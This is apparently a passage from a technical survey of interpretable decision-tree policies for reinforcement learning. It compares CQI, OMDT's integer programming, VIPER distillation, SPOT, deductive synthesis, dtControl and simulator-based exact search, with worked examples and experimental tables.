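Conservative Q-Improvement (CQI), the algorithm of Roth and colleagues, goes back to Q-values and to leaves that name a single action, but it splits a leaf only when it expects the policy to improve. Each leaf stores a Q-value for every action, its visit frequency and a list of candidate splits, with a few possible thresholds for each feature. For every candidate, it keeps separate Q-values and visit frequencies for the two sides. After an action a in leaf L, CQI computes the expected gain from each candidate:

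gain = F · [ f_left · (max Q_left − Q(L, a)) + f_right · (max Q_right − Q(L, a)) ]

The factors f_left and f_right are the visit frequencies of the two sides. F is the product of the visit frequencies on the path from the root to L, so improvements in rarely visited parts of the tree receive little weight.

The grid world shows how this differs from a test on values. Suppose the tree already has the optimal test, x ≤ 1, and the agent visits the two cells on the left equally often. With exact estimates, "right" is worth 99 in the lower cell and 98.01 in the upper one, so their shared leaf has the average, 98.505. A split on y would raise the estimate on one side by 0.495 and lower it on the other by the same amount. The gain is zero, so CQI does not split the leaf, whereas U-Tree's test eventually could.

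CQI makes a split when the best gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold shrinks slightly at each step without a split, to 0.9999 of its previous value in the experiments, and returns to its starting value after a split. This favors the splits with the largest gains and gives the new leaves time to improve their estimates before the next split.

Roth and colleagues tested CQI in RobotNav, a two-dimensional simulation in which a robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They compared it with their own implementation of the Pyeatt method, which they considered the best existing way to learn a tree by reinforcement learning. Each row in the table averages ten runs of 500,000 training steps each, and the node counts include leaves.

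| Method | Nodes | Reward per episode | Standard deviation of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt method | 194.2 | −75.73 | 59.05 |
| CQI, tuned for reward | 20.2 | −18.59 | 0.45 |
| CQI, tuned for size | 7 | −27.20 | 26.50 |

The average for the smallest trees is misleading because one of the ten runs failed. The other nine averaged −18.8, almost the same as the trees with about 20 nodes, so three tests were usually enough for this task. The best Pyeatt run reached −19.58 and the worst −182.57.

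The tree sizes depend heavily on the algorithms' settings. The Pyeatt method waited for 5,000 records in a leaf before considering a split, which allows about 100 splits in 500,000 steps if new leaves start without records. A tree of 194 nodes has about 97 splits, so the method apparently split almost as often as it could. In CQI's smallest trees, the threshold started at 10 million and took about 160,000 steps to fall to 1. If useful splits have gains of around 1, there was only time for the three splits these trees have. With a starting threshold above 100 million, the reward fell below −100 because training ended before the tree had enough splits.

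Roth and colleagues also forced the Pyeatt method to produce small trees by making it wait for 50,000 records before splitting. The trees had 19 to 21 nodes and scored about −102.6, far below CQI's trees of the same size. This suggests that CQI chooses better splits, but the comparison is not clean because the Pyeatt method had time for only about ten splits, and the last ones came too late for the new leaves to learn much.

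CQI still never removes a test, and Roth and colleagues suggest rebalancing the tree during training as future work. They report that preliminary experiments in other environments showed the same pattern, but give figures only for RobotNav. VIPER had appeared a year earlier, but they did not compare their tree with a seven-node tree distilled from a network, which might have done just as well. Earlier studies lack this comparison too. Chapman and Kaelbling compared trees with networks that learned the task themselves, as did Finney and colleagues. McCallum used a hand-written policy as the baseline, and Das Gupta and colleagues used a linear policy. These experiments give good reason to split on improvements in the policy instead of differences in value, but none of them measures the imitation gap.

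## Provably optimal trees compared with distilled ones

A distilled tree may get a lower return than its expert because no tree of that size can do better, or because the training method missed a better tree. A proven optimum shows how much of the gap comes from each. Comparing two heuristics cannot show this, because both may have missed the better tree. Suppose the best tree of depth 3 has a normalized return of .96, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the unrestricted optimum scores 1. The size limit then accounts for a loss of .04, and any further loss comes from the method.

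Vos and Verwer made this comparison in 2023 with OMDT ("optimal MDP decision trees"). OMDT turns the search for the best tree of a given depth into a mixed-integer linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, the commercial solver Gurobi finds a tree and proves that no other tree of that depth earns more reward.

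### Policies as flows

The usual linear program for an MDP has one variable per state, the state's value. It has no variables for actions, so there is no easy way to require that the actions come from a tree. Vos and Verwer therefore start from the dual, an equivalent program whose variables describe what the agent does. The variable x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, where a visit after t steps counts only γᵗ. The program is:

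maximize Σₛ Σₐ x(s, a) · R(s, a)

subject to Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σₛ′ Σₐ P(s | s′, a) · x(s′, a), for every state s

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a) is the probability that action a leads from s′ to s. *SPOT* describes the constraint as a balance of flows. The flow out of a state equals the flow in, which is the episodes that start there plus the discounted arrivals from earlier states.

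As a small example, suppose the agent in the grid world starts equally often in each of the four cells, with γ = 0.99. The table lists each cell's total frequency under two trees that both go right when x ≤ 1.

| Cell | Down when x > 1 | Left when x > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0.25 | 25 |
| Lower left | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Upper right | 0.4975 | 25 |
| Goal | 99.0025 | 49.75 |

Both columns add up to 100, which is 1/(1 − γ). Only actions in the goal earn a reward, so the goal's frequency equals the expected return. Under the first tree, the upper right cell receives 0.25 from episodes that start there and 0.99 × 0.25 from the upper left cell, and passes all of it on to the goal. Under the second tree, the flow from the upper row circulates between the two upper cells and never reaches the goal.

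### Constraints that force the policy to be a tree

Without further constraints, the program finds the unrestricted optimum. OMDT adds variables that describe a tree of fixed shape, all of which must be 0 or 1:

1. Each inner node m chooses one test. The variable b(m, j, k) is 1 if the node compares feature j with threshold k, and Σⱼ Σₖ b(m, j, k) = 1.
2. The test sends each state left or right. OMDT computes in advance a table side(s, j, k), which is 0 if state s lies at or below threshold k on feature j and 1 if it lies above. The direction of state s at node m is then d(s, m) = Σⱼ Σₖ side(s, j, k) · b(m, j, k), with 0 for left and 1 for right.
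3. Each leaf t chooses one action. The variable c(t, a) is 1 if the leaf names action a, and Σₐ c(t, a) = 1.
4. The leaf that a state reaches determines the policy π(s, a) in that state. Let A(t) be the set of nodes above leaf t, divided into the nodes L(t) where the path to t goes left and the nodes R(t) where it goes right. For every state, action and leaf,

   Σ_{m in L(t)} (1 − d(s, m)) + Σ_{m in R(t)} d(s, m) + c(t, a) − |A(t)| ≤ π(s, a)

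The left-hand side is 1 if state s follows the whole path to t and t names a. Otherwise it is 0 or less, and the constraint has no effect.
5. The policy takes one action in each state, so Σₐ π(s, a) = 1.
6. The agent can use only that action, so x(s, a) ≤ M · π(s, a), with M = 1/(1 − γ).

The last constraint links the frequencies to the tree. If π(s, a) is 0, the frequency of that action must be 0. If π(s, a) is 1, the constraint does not restrict the frequency, because no frequency can exceed M. A state reaches that maximum only if every episode starts in it and never leaves.

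In the grid world, a one-test tree can use either of two useful tests, x ≤ 1 or y ≤ 1, and any of four actions in each leaf. That makes 32 trees, two of which are optimal. Suppose the solver picks x ≤ 1 and puts "right" in the left leaf. For the upper left cell, d is 0, so the left-hand side in step 4 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the policy has to take the action "right" in that cell. All of the cell's flow then moves to the upper right cell.

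Listing every tree quickly becomes impractical. On a four-by-four frozen lake, each decision node can use one of six useful tests, and each leaf can choose one of four actions. A tree of depth 3 has seven decision nodes and eight leaves, which gives 6⁷ × 4⁸, or about 18 billion, possible trees. OMDT describes all of them with 735 constraints.

To search this space, a solver first drops the requirement that the variables be whole numbers. The relaxed program is much easier to solve, and its maximum is an upper bound on the return of any tree in the space. The solver then fixes some of the variables at 0 or 1, solves the relaxed program again for each case, and discards every case whose bound is no higher than the return of the best tree found so far. Vos and Verwer count a tree as optimal when its return is within 0.01 percent of the remaining bound.

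Bounds of this kind can be very loose, which is why proving a tree optimal often takes much longer than finding a good one. In the grid world, the best trees with no test, "always right" and "always down", have a return of 49.75. In the relaxed program, however, the single leaf can be half "right" and half "down". The policy variables for both actions are then 0.5 in every cell, and step 6 allows each frequency to reach 50. The agent can therefore go right in the left-hand cells, go down in the upper right cell, and split its actions in the goal between the two. The relaxed program has a maximum of 99.0025, about twice the return of the best real tree of this size.

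OMDT needs the constant M only in step 6. An earlier program by Vos and Verwer for classification trees also used such constants to trace paths through the tree. They report that replacing those constants with the precomputed table of sides gives the solver much better bounds.

### The comparison on 13 MDPs

Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 small MDPs, most of them familiar test problems. In the three frozen lakes, the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and each move is equally likely to go in the intended direction or either of the two perpendicular to it. In three computer networks, crashes spread between neighbouring machines and an administrator can reboot one machine at a time. In another task, a tiger hunts an antelope that jumps at random. In the XOR task, the agent receives a reward of 1 for the correct action and −1 for the wrong one, then moves to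 a random state.

Vos and Verwer solved each MDP exactly by value iteration, a standard planning method, and gave VIPER the resulting Q-values as its expert. A poor result therefore cannot be due to a badly trained network. Both methods were limited to a tree depth of 3 and two hours on one processor core. The table lists the average normalized return over three runs.

| MDP | States | VIPER | OMDT | Optimum proved |
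|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Traffic lights | 361 | .98 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | 16 | .67 | .96 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 8 by 8 | 64 | .83 | .95 | yes |
| XOR | 200 | .34 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | .19 | .68 | no |
| Computer network 1 | 256 | .88 | .92 | no |
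| Computer network 2 | 256 | .59 | .58 | no |
| Tree-shaped network | 128 | .57 | .70 | no |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −.10 | .52 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | .80 | .43 | no |

Vos and Verwer write that OMDT wins on 11 of the 13 MDPs, but this count includes three ties. OMDT scored higher than VIPER on eight MDPs and lower on two. In the three ties, the distilled trees performed as well as the unrestricted optimum, so copying the expert did not lower their scores.

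The clearest evidence comes from the seven MDPs with a proof of optimality. The best tree of depth 3 scored at least .95 on all of them, so the size limit lowered scores only slightly. VIPER matched that tree on three of the seven. On the other four it scored .02, .12, .29 and .66 lower, even though a better small tree existed.

Without a proof of optimality, OMDT's score is only a lower bound on the best tree's score. VIPER's score is also a lower bound, because its tree has the same maximum depth. VIPER scored .80 in tic-tac-toe at depth 3, so the best tree of that depth must score at least .80. OMDT scored only .43 because its search ran out of time. It had even found a tree scoring .61 at depth 2, which also counts as a tree of depth 3.

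Scores that haven't been proved optimal can also differ between studies. *SPOT* reran OMDT for an hour and got .81 on the tiger task and .77 on the second computer network, compared with .52 and .58 after two hours in the original experiment. If the two studies use the same scale, VIPER's narrow win on that network disappears, but they may not, because the same rerun gives −1.01 for tic-tac-toe.

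The result also depended on the time limit, and after five minutes OMDT was ahead on only five MDPs and behind on seven. VIPER was sometimes slower than OMDT because it spends much of its time running policies in the environment. On XOR, VIPER took about 2,000 seconds, while OMDT found a tree and proved it optimal in 50. But in tic-tac-toe, VIPER took 21 seconds to produce a better tree than OMDT found in two hours.

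### How depth changes the result

Vos and Verwer repeated the experiment with other tree depths. The next table shows the number of MDPs on which each method had the higher average return, with returns compared at two decimal places.

| Maximum depth | Optimum proved | OMDT higher | Equal | VIPER higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

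VIPER does better relative to OMDT with larger trees because a deeper tree can copy more of the expert and OMDT's exact search has far more trees to consider. On the smallest lake, VIPER scored 0.67 and OMDT 0.96 at depth 3, but both reached 1.00 at depth 4. On the second computer network and in tic-tac-toe, VIPER was ahead at depth 4 because OMDT had not finished its search.

At depth 2, VIPER fell short of a proven optimum on nine MDPs, but on six of these the gap was only .05 or less. The case for direct optimization therefore depends on the minority of tasks where the gap is large, which are hard to identify in advance.

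A few of the proofs show limits that no training method could overcome. The best one-test tree for the tiger scores −.36, which is worse than moving at random. That tree has two leaves, so it can use only two of the tiger's actions, while a random policy uses them all.

### Copying the wrong policy or copying it badly

VIPER fits its trees with CART, which chooses splits greedily, so its shortfall reflects more than the imitation gap. In the XOR task, OMDT found a depth-2 tree with a perfect score, while VIPER scored only .13 at that depth. VIPER did badly because greedy splitting handles XOR poorly, not because it copied an expert. The largest difference in the experiment is therefore evidence for exact search, not against distillation.

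The results at depth 1 are more informative about imitation, since CART can try every test and there are no later splits for it to overlook. VIPER fell short on eight MDPs, including by .28 on the tiger task, .15 on the smallest lake and .08 on the traffic lights. Imitation does not explain all of this shortfall, because VIPER also lost .10 on XOR, where a more accurate copy always earns more. Part of its loss must therefore come from how CART scores splits or from the random sampling of states. Vos and Verwer did not test VIPER with an exact tree learner in place of CART, which would have shown how much of the loss was due to CART.

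To find the cause, they ran each tree 10,000 times on the 12-by-12 lake and plotted the agent's paths over the map, along with the action the tree chose in each cell. The expert often travels through the right-hand part of the lake, and VIPER's tree uses some of its eight leaves to copy the expert's actions there. But an agent following VIPER's tree never gets that far, so those leaves don't affect its return, and the remaining leaves are too few to steer it around the holes on the left. OMDT's tree uses its leaves in the part of the lake that its agent crosses.

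VIPER adds states visited by its own students, but it also keeps those from the expert's episodes and from earlier students, so a small tree has to give up accuracy in one part of the lake to gain it in the other. VIPER's weights do not help, because they do not depend on whether the student can reach a state.

Allowing VIPER more leaves did not solve the problem at the depths tested. On this lake, its score fell from .30 at depth 2 to .19 at depths 3 and 4, while OMDT's rose from .34 to .68 and then .81. The explanation fits this lake well, but this is a single map. Vos and Verwer did not count how many leaves VIPER wasted across the 13 MDPs, so the share of its losses elsewhere that came from wasted leaves is unknown.

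Imitation can also waste tests on states that the student does reach. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, give the example of a slippery maze where the agent can end up in any cell under any policy. The maze has a single optimal policy, which takes 12.8 steps on average to reach the exit, and a tree needs a depth of 4 to represent it exactly. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. It steers the agent away from a staircase-shaped corner where the optimal actions change from cell to cell. If the agent slips into that corner anyway, the tree may send it against a wall until it happens to slip out. Accepting poor actions in a few cells adds half a step on average and makes the tree two levels shallower. A learner that copies the optimal policy does not look for this trade-off, because it treats the expert's actions as fixed.

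### Copying the expert exactly

A distilled tree can avoid losing any return if its size is unlimited. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that converts a controller stored as a table of states and actions into a tree. Like CART, the tool splits greedily, and it stops only when every leaf contains a single action. The resulting tree represents the table exactly, so any property proved for the controller also holds for the tree. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) points out that such a tree does not generalize as trees in machine learning do.

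Vos and Verwer applied dtControl to the optimal policies for their 13 MDPs. The resulting trees all had a normalized return of 1, but most were far larger than OMDT's. In 3D navigation, where a robot crosses a cube of 125 cells and each cell may make it disappear, dtControl's tree had 68 tests and OMDT's had seven, though both were optimal. VIPER's tree of depth 3 also scored 1.00 there, so the difference in size comes from copying the policy exactly, not from distillation itself.

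Some of the 68 tests probably concern cells that the robot never enters. Vos and Verwer removed only the states that no policy can reach, so many states that the optimal policy avoids remained. Andriushchenko and colleagues also deleted those states before running dtControl on their own set of MDPs, and some of the trees became five to ten times smaller. The trees then had to match the policy only in states the agent could reach by following it.

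The choice among equally acceptable actions can matter even more. Ashok and colleagues studied controllers that list several safe actions for each state. One of them keeps the temperature in a ten-room building within a set range using heaters in two of the rooms. A tree that preserved every safe action needed 8,648 tests. When the researchers kept only the action with the smallest control input in each state before building the tree, it still needed 2,703. When they kept a random safe action in each state instead, it needed about 21,000.

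Their own method chooses among the safe actions only while building the tree. At each node, it gives every state the safe action most common among the states at that node, then splits the states and counts again on each side. The resulting tree has three tests, is as safe as the others, and shows that the controller needs thermometers in only two of the ten rooms.

An expert's arbitrary choices caused problems for one-test trees in the grid world. They can also make an exact copy thousands of times larger than necessary, as the heating example shows. The remedy allows only actions on the list of acceptable ones, so it would not find the slippery maze's depth-2 tree, which is much smaller but has a slightly lower return.

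### Limits of the exact method

OMDT needs to know every transition probability and reward, whereas VIPER needs only an expert and a simulator. The experiment therefore compares distillation with exact planning, not with direct reinforcement learning. The dissertation *Decision Tree Learning* (2025) describes OMDT as assuming a perfect mathematical description of the problem and covers learning from interaction in a separate chapter. Vos and Verwer also tried a direct reinforcement learning method that trains soft trees by gradient descent, but left it out of the analysis because it did not outperform a random policy.

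The proofs also apply only to the trees that the program allows, which are axis-aligned, take one fixed action in each leaf and have a given maximum depth. With a finite list of states, OMDT needs to consider only a finite list of thresholds, because thresholds that separate the states in the same way produce the same policy. For a continuous task, an engineer would first have to divide the states into a finite number of cells, and the proof would then hold only for this simplified model.

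The most immediate obstacle is the size of the optimization program. The number of constraints grows roughly with the product of the numbers of states, actions and leaves, and each extra level of depth doubles the number of leaves. Tic-tac-toe at depth 3 already requires 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints, and the solver's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the program. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran OMDT on 21 MDPs of up to about 10,000 states, at depths up to 8. In most cases it reached their 20-minute limit without proving a tree optimal.

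## Exact search on larger problems

At depth 3, OMDT proved trees optimal on MDPs with up to 533 states, but on tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, it had found only a poor tree after two hours. Several later methods also search for small trees with a high return, and they scale to larger MDPs. The main comparisons are with OMDT, with exact copies of an optimal policy and among the newer methods, not with VIPER, so they don't show whether optimized trees keep their lead over distilled ones on larger problems.

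### Improving a tree step by step

OMDT puts a tree and all its consequences into one program, in which each state's visit frequency depends on those of other states. *SPOT* breaks the problem up by alternating between two steps. It first evaluates the current tree, which gives the expected return from every state. It then looks for the tree π, within the depth limit, that maximizes

Σₛ w(s) · Q_old(s, π(s))

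Here Q_old(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the current tree from then on. The weight w(s) is, in theory, the discounted number of times the agent visits s when following the current tree. The exact loss behind VIPER has a similar form, but it uses an expert's Q-values where SPOT uses those of its own current tree.

Because Q_old stays fixed during the second step, a state's contribution depends only on the action in the leaf it reaches, so branch and bound requires much less computation. The search divides the possible trees into regions by restricting which nodes split, what they test and which actions the leaves assign. It computes an upper bound for a region by choosing the best tree in the region separately for each state, which only requires listing the leaves that the state can still reach. If all of those leaves already assign the same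 action, the state's contribution is fixed for every smaller region inside this one. Unlike a general solver such as Gurobi, the search never has to branch on variables for individual states, and the number of these variables grows with the MDP.

The new search is much faster than Gurobi. On a model of the FireWire protocol with 4,093 states, one step at depth 3 took Gurobi 11,528 seconds and the new search 15.9 seconds on ten cores. On the largest MDP, a model of computers sharing a communication channel with 7,958 states, Gurobi had not finished after 14,800 seconds, while the new search took 43 seconds. On tic-tac-toe and the tiger task, neither finished within 14,800 seconds. These times are for a single step, and a full run takes many steps.

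The next table shows the normalized returns at depth 3 when each method had an hour. In the last column, SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes.

| MDP | States | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT from an OMDT tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer network 1 | 256 | .94 | .94 | .94 |
| Computer network 2 | 256 | .77 | .81 | .81 |
| Tiger and antelope | 625 | .81 | .84 | .65 |
| Shared channel, small | 1,038 | .00 | .00 | .00 |
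| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | −1.01 | −1.01 | −1.02 |
| Wireless network 1 | 2,954 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FireWire | 4,093 | .05 | −.01 | .64 |
| Wireless network 2 | 6,825 | .99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared channel, large | 7,958 | −.01 | −.01 | .00 |

*SPOT* reports a gain of 506 percent on the small shared channel, but the rise is from 0.0005 to 0.003. The only large improvement at depth 3 is on FireWire, and it required OMDT's tree as a starting point. Results at depth 4 favor SPOT more clearly. Without a starting tree, it scored higher than OMDT on seven of the nine MDPs, including .64 against −.01 on FireWire and 1.00 against .38 on the second wireless network. OMDT scored .99 on that network at depth 3, and a depth-3 tree is also allowed at depth 4, so the drop to .38 shows that its search ran out of time.

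### Why the best step need not lead to the best tree

Given enough time, the branch-and-bound search finds the best tree for the objective above. That objective assumes that the agent goes back to the old tree after one action, so the tree that maximizes it can differ from the tree with the highest return. *SPOT* claims that the whole procedure still converges to the optimum if all weights are positive and trees of the allowed size can represent an optimal policy of the MDP. The second condition often fails under a size limit. On the frozen lakes, for instance, no tree of depth 3 reaches the unrestricted optimum.

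The two conditions are also too weak, as a small example shows. An episode starts in one of three rooms, each equally likely. In rooms 1 and 2, action A ends the episode with a reward of 1, and action B leads to room 3. In room 3, B ends the episode with a reward of 1.5, and A ends it with nothing. With γ = 0.99, the best policy is to take B everywhere, which earns about 1.49 on average. A tree with no tests can represent this policy. Suppose that the tree may have no tests and that SPOT starts from "always A", which earns 0.67:

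| Room | Q_old for A | Q_old for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 2 | 1.5 |

B looks worthless in rooms 1 and 2 because the old tree would take A in room 3. "Always A" has the higher total, so it stays the best choice at every later step. The convergence proof works only if the tree can represent the improved policy at each step. Here that policy takes A in two rooms and B in the third, so the tree would need a test to represent it. OMDT would avoid this problem because it scores each tree by that tree's own return.

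The experiments also depart from the theory. All weights are set to 1, each step stops after five minutes, and each parameter of the tree is allowed to change with a probability of only one half. The values are also computed as if the agent sometimes acted at random. This would get the search unstuck in the three-room example, since B would then have some value in rooms 1 and 2, but it gives no general guarantee. SPOT is best seen as a strong heuristic, and its scores are lower bounds on what the best tree can achieve.

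### Discarding whole families of trees

Andriushchenko and colleagues keep the goal of finding the best tree up to a given depth, but replace the integer program with two other tools. One is an ordinary MDP solver, which can handle millions of states. The other is a logic solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Their method, deductive synthesis, works on families of trees that have the same shape:

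1. For each state, find the actions that at least one tree in the family would take there, and remove all other actions from the MDP.
2. Solve the reduced MDP without requiring the policy to be a tree. No tree in the family can do better than this solution.
3. If the solution is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the whole family.
4. Otherwise, ask the logic solver whether some tree in the family represents the solution exactly. If one does, it becomes the new best tree, and the family needs no further search.
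5. If none does, the logic solver returns a small set of decisions that conflict, often involving only two states. The method then looks for two trees that differ in a single choice, such as one threshold, and that between them make all the conflicting decisions. It splits the family at that choice and repeats the procedure on both parts.

In the grid world, suppose that episodes start equally often in each cell and that the tree is a single leaf, with no tests allowed. All four actions are possible everywhere at first, so step 2 gives the unrestricted optimum of 99.0025. No single leaf can represent that policy, because it takes "right" in the lower left cell and "down" in the upper right cell. The two trees in step 5 are "always right" and "always down", each with a return of 49.75. The method can then split the family into trees that use "right" or "up" and trees that use "down" or "left".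 A policy that can choose between "right" and "up" in every cell returns at most 49.75, and so does one that can choose between "down" and "left". Neither part can contain a better tree than those already found, so the method discards both, which proves that 49.75 is the best possible return.

Given enough time, this search always finds the best tree, and its bounds account for the full course of an episode, which SPOT's steps do not. However, the number of families can grow enormously with depth. On the 21 MDPs where Andriushchenko and colleagues ran OMDT, deductive synthesis usually hit the 20-minute limit too. The proof of optimality is therefore the first thing these methods lose as problems grow, and the useful comparison is between the best trees each found within the time limit.

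On the ten smaller models, OMDT and deductive synthesis did about equally well, though OMDT found slightly better trees on the 12-by-12 lake and the second computer network. On the eleven larger models, with up to about 10,000 states, OMDT did not beat deductive synthesis at any depth. On three of these, deductive synthesis came within 1 percent of the optimum, while OMDT hardly improved on a tree without tests. One of the three is a shared-channel model almost exactly the same size as the one on which SPOT scored about zero. The scores are not directly comparable, because Andriushchenko and colleagues defined their own rewards and gave the agent an extra action, but they suggest that a size limit alone does not explain SPOT's low score.

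The extra action is to choose at random among the available actions. The agent also chooses at random when a leaf's action is unavailable in the current state. Random choices can make trees much smaller. In the grid world, a single leaf that always moves at random has a return of about 95.3, almost twice that of the best fixed action, because the agent eventually reaches the goal by chance. However, a person who reads the tree no longer knows exactly what the agent will do.

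With this fallback, the method found an optimal tree with no tests for a model with a million states, while dtControl's exact copy of an optimal policy had about 393,000. Results on other very large models were less impressive. For a Pac-Man model with 853,000 states, the method found a tree with six tests and a normalized return of .76, while the exact copy had 144 tests. For a FireWire model with 1.1 million states, the search took 52 minutes to find a tree with eight tests and a return of .85. The exact copy had 12 tests, so the smaller tree lost 15 percent of the return with only four fewer tests.

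### Shrinking a given tree with a bounded loss

When no small tree is good enough, the same search can shrink a large one. Andriushchenko and colleagues start with a tree, built by dtControl, that exactly copies an optimal policy. They choose a subtree of depth 7 and, with the rest of the tree fixed, search for a smaller replacement that keeps the whole tree's return within 1 percent of the optimum. They then move on to the next subtree. Each search only has to consider the states that reach the chosen subtree, which may be a small part of the MDP.

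They tried this on two models where the search from scratch had failed. For a shared-channel model with 1.5 million states, dtControl's tree had 236 tests and a depth of 19. After 30 minutes and 24 replacements, it had 22 tests and a depth of 6, with a normalized return of .99. The other model, a protocol by which several processes reach agreement, has only 23,000 states but proved harder. After an hour, its tree had shrunk from 841 tests to 452, still far too many to read. Neither final tree is necessarily the smallest with its return, because the method never changes the whole tree at once.

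This procedure combines both approaches to tree policies by first copying an expert and then optimizing the copy for return. In *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs*, Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues (2025) developed it into a repeated local search that passes the tree back and forth between the two tools. They report much smaller trees on MDPs far too large for methods that search for an optimal tree.

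The most recent successor, *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026), limits the loss in return instead of the size of the tree. The user chooses the largest acceptable loss, ε, and the tool tries to build a small tree that stays within it. It first solves the MDP exactly and removes every state where the decision cannot matter enough, including states that the agent never reaches and states from which the best and worst possible outcomes differ by less than ε. It then grows a tree greedily on the remaining states and prunes it. A model checker computes the tree's exact return, and if the loss exceeds ε, the tool simplifies less aggressively.

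The tool also keeps several good actions for each state where possible, so that neighbouring states can share a leaf. It keeps only those optimal actions that have some chance of bringing the agent closer to the goal, because an agent that follows other optimal actions might never reach it. Suppose two rooms each have one door to the goal and one to the other room, and the only objective is to reach the goal eventually. Every door then has the optimal value, but an agent that always takes the connecting doors never reaches the goal.

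In a small example, a robot on a slope has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and it sometimes slides downhill. The exact tree had 33 nodes, including leaves. Removing irrelevant states reduced it to 21 with no loss of value, and allowing the probability of success to fall by 0.001 reduced it to five. With the five-node tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, right to the corner, and then down. This is slightly riskier than the optimal route because the robot can slide into an obstacle on the way up.

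Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 benchmarks, most of which have between 40,000 and 500,000 states. They count a tree as explainable if it has at most 15 nodes, the size of a full tree of depth 3. The tool found a tree that small on 15 benchmarks with no permitted loss, on 28 with a loss of one millionth and on 30 with a loss of 0.01. These counts use the smallest tree from 12 configurations. Deductive synthesis solved only 15 of the benchmarks within 20 minutes, and nine of its trees were larger. Some were larger than necessary even though the method is meant to find minimal trees, which Kinská and colleagues attribute to an internal time limit or a bug. Part of the difference may also arise because deductive synthesis minimizes depth instead of nodes, and because the newer tool can use tests taken from the model's source code.

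With a permitted loss of 0.01, 18 of the 38 trees had a single node, which reflects the benchmarks as much as the tool. In one protocol, processes pass tokens until only one token is left. Every possible policy succeeds with probability 1, so there is nothing to decide, yet the older dtControl produced a tree of 1,317 nodes for it. The million-state model that needed no tests is a larger version of the same protocol. A large number of states is therefore weak evidence that a method can solve hard decision problems. Kinská and colleagues also found no clear relation between a model's size and the running time.

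### Search with only a simulator

Unlike the methods so far, the algorithm in *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) does not need the transition probabilities. It needs a simulator that it can run from chosen starting states, a list of allowed thresholds for each feature, and a limit on the size of the tree. It goes through all possible trees in order of size, runs them in the simulator, and returns the one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps or, in a balancing task, keeps the system balanced longest.

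Without shortcuts, there are too many trees to check each one. With 40 possible tests and two actions, there are about a million ways to fill in a tree with three tests, and about 42 trillion for a full tree with seven. The main shortcut is trace-based pruning, which uses the record of one run to rule out other trees. Suppose the root tests whether a feature s is at least 1, and s takes the values 0.4, 2.8 and 2.3 during the run. The test is false for the first value and true for the others. Raising the threshold to 2 would not change any of these results, so the agent would take the same actions, and because the simulator is deterministic, the run would be identical. The algorithm can skip that tree and try a threshold of 3, which changes the results for 2.8 and 2.3.

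To apply this to larger trees, the algorithm stores the smallest value for which each test was true in the runs so far. The next threshold must be higher than that value. If a test was never true, the algorithm can skip all higher thresholds for that feature. It also stops a run as soon as the tree can no longer beat the best one found. These shortcuts never discard the only optimal tree.

Demirović and colleagues tested the algorithm on three standard control tasks with two actions each: climbing a hill (MountainCar), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), and swinging a pendulum upright with a motor. The table shows how many depth-2 trees the algorithm had to run from a single starting state, averaged over ten trials.

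| Task | Without trace-based pruning | With trace-based pruning |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2.2 million | 49,000 |
| MountainCar | 518,000 | 20,000 |
| Pendulum | 845,000 | 126,000 |

With 100 starting states instead of one, the pruned search ran at most about twice as many trees, because it rejects most trees after one bad run. Larger trees and finer thresholds slowed the search more. At depth 3, raising the limit from three tests to six increased the time from 0.1 to 14 seconds for MountainCar and from 0.1 to 40 seconds for CartPole. Going from 5 to 20 thresholds per feature increased the time for MountainCar from 6 seconds to more than seven minutes. In CartPole, however, the search took 24 minutes with 10 thresholds and 10 seconds with 15, because the 15 thresholds allowed a tree that balanced the pole for the full 10,000 steps, and the search could stop when it found that tree.

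Exact search can therefore find small optimal trees for tasks with a few features and actions. Demirović and colleagues did not compare their trees with distilled ones because, they said, no other method works under the same conditions. Testing a distilled tree from the same starting states would still have shown how it compared with the known optimum.

### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | Needs | Guarantees | Largest problem tested |
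|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT | Full model | The best tree for one step, if the step finishes | 7,958 states |
| Deductive synthesis | Full model | The best tree up to a given depth, if the search finishes | 1.1 million states, or 1.5 million when shrinking a tree |
| dtControl 2+ε | Full model and a permitted loss | A return within the permitted loss, at any size | 530,965 states |
| Trace-based search | Deterministic simulator, list of thresholds, starting states | The best tree for those thresholds and starting states, if the search finishes | Three control tasks, trees of depth 3 |

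Trace-based search has the lightest requirements, but it needs a deterministic environment. On a slippery lake, two trees that agree on every state of one run could still differ on the next, so one run would not justify skipping a tree. The guarantee also covers only the listed starting states, so a tree that is optimal for 100 listed states may fail from a state outside the list.

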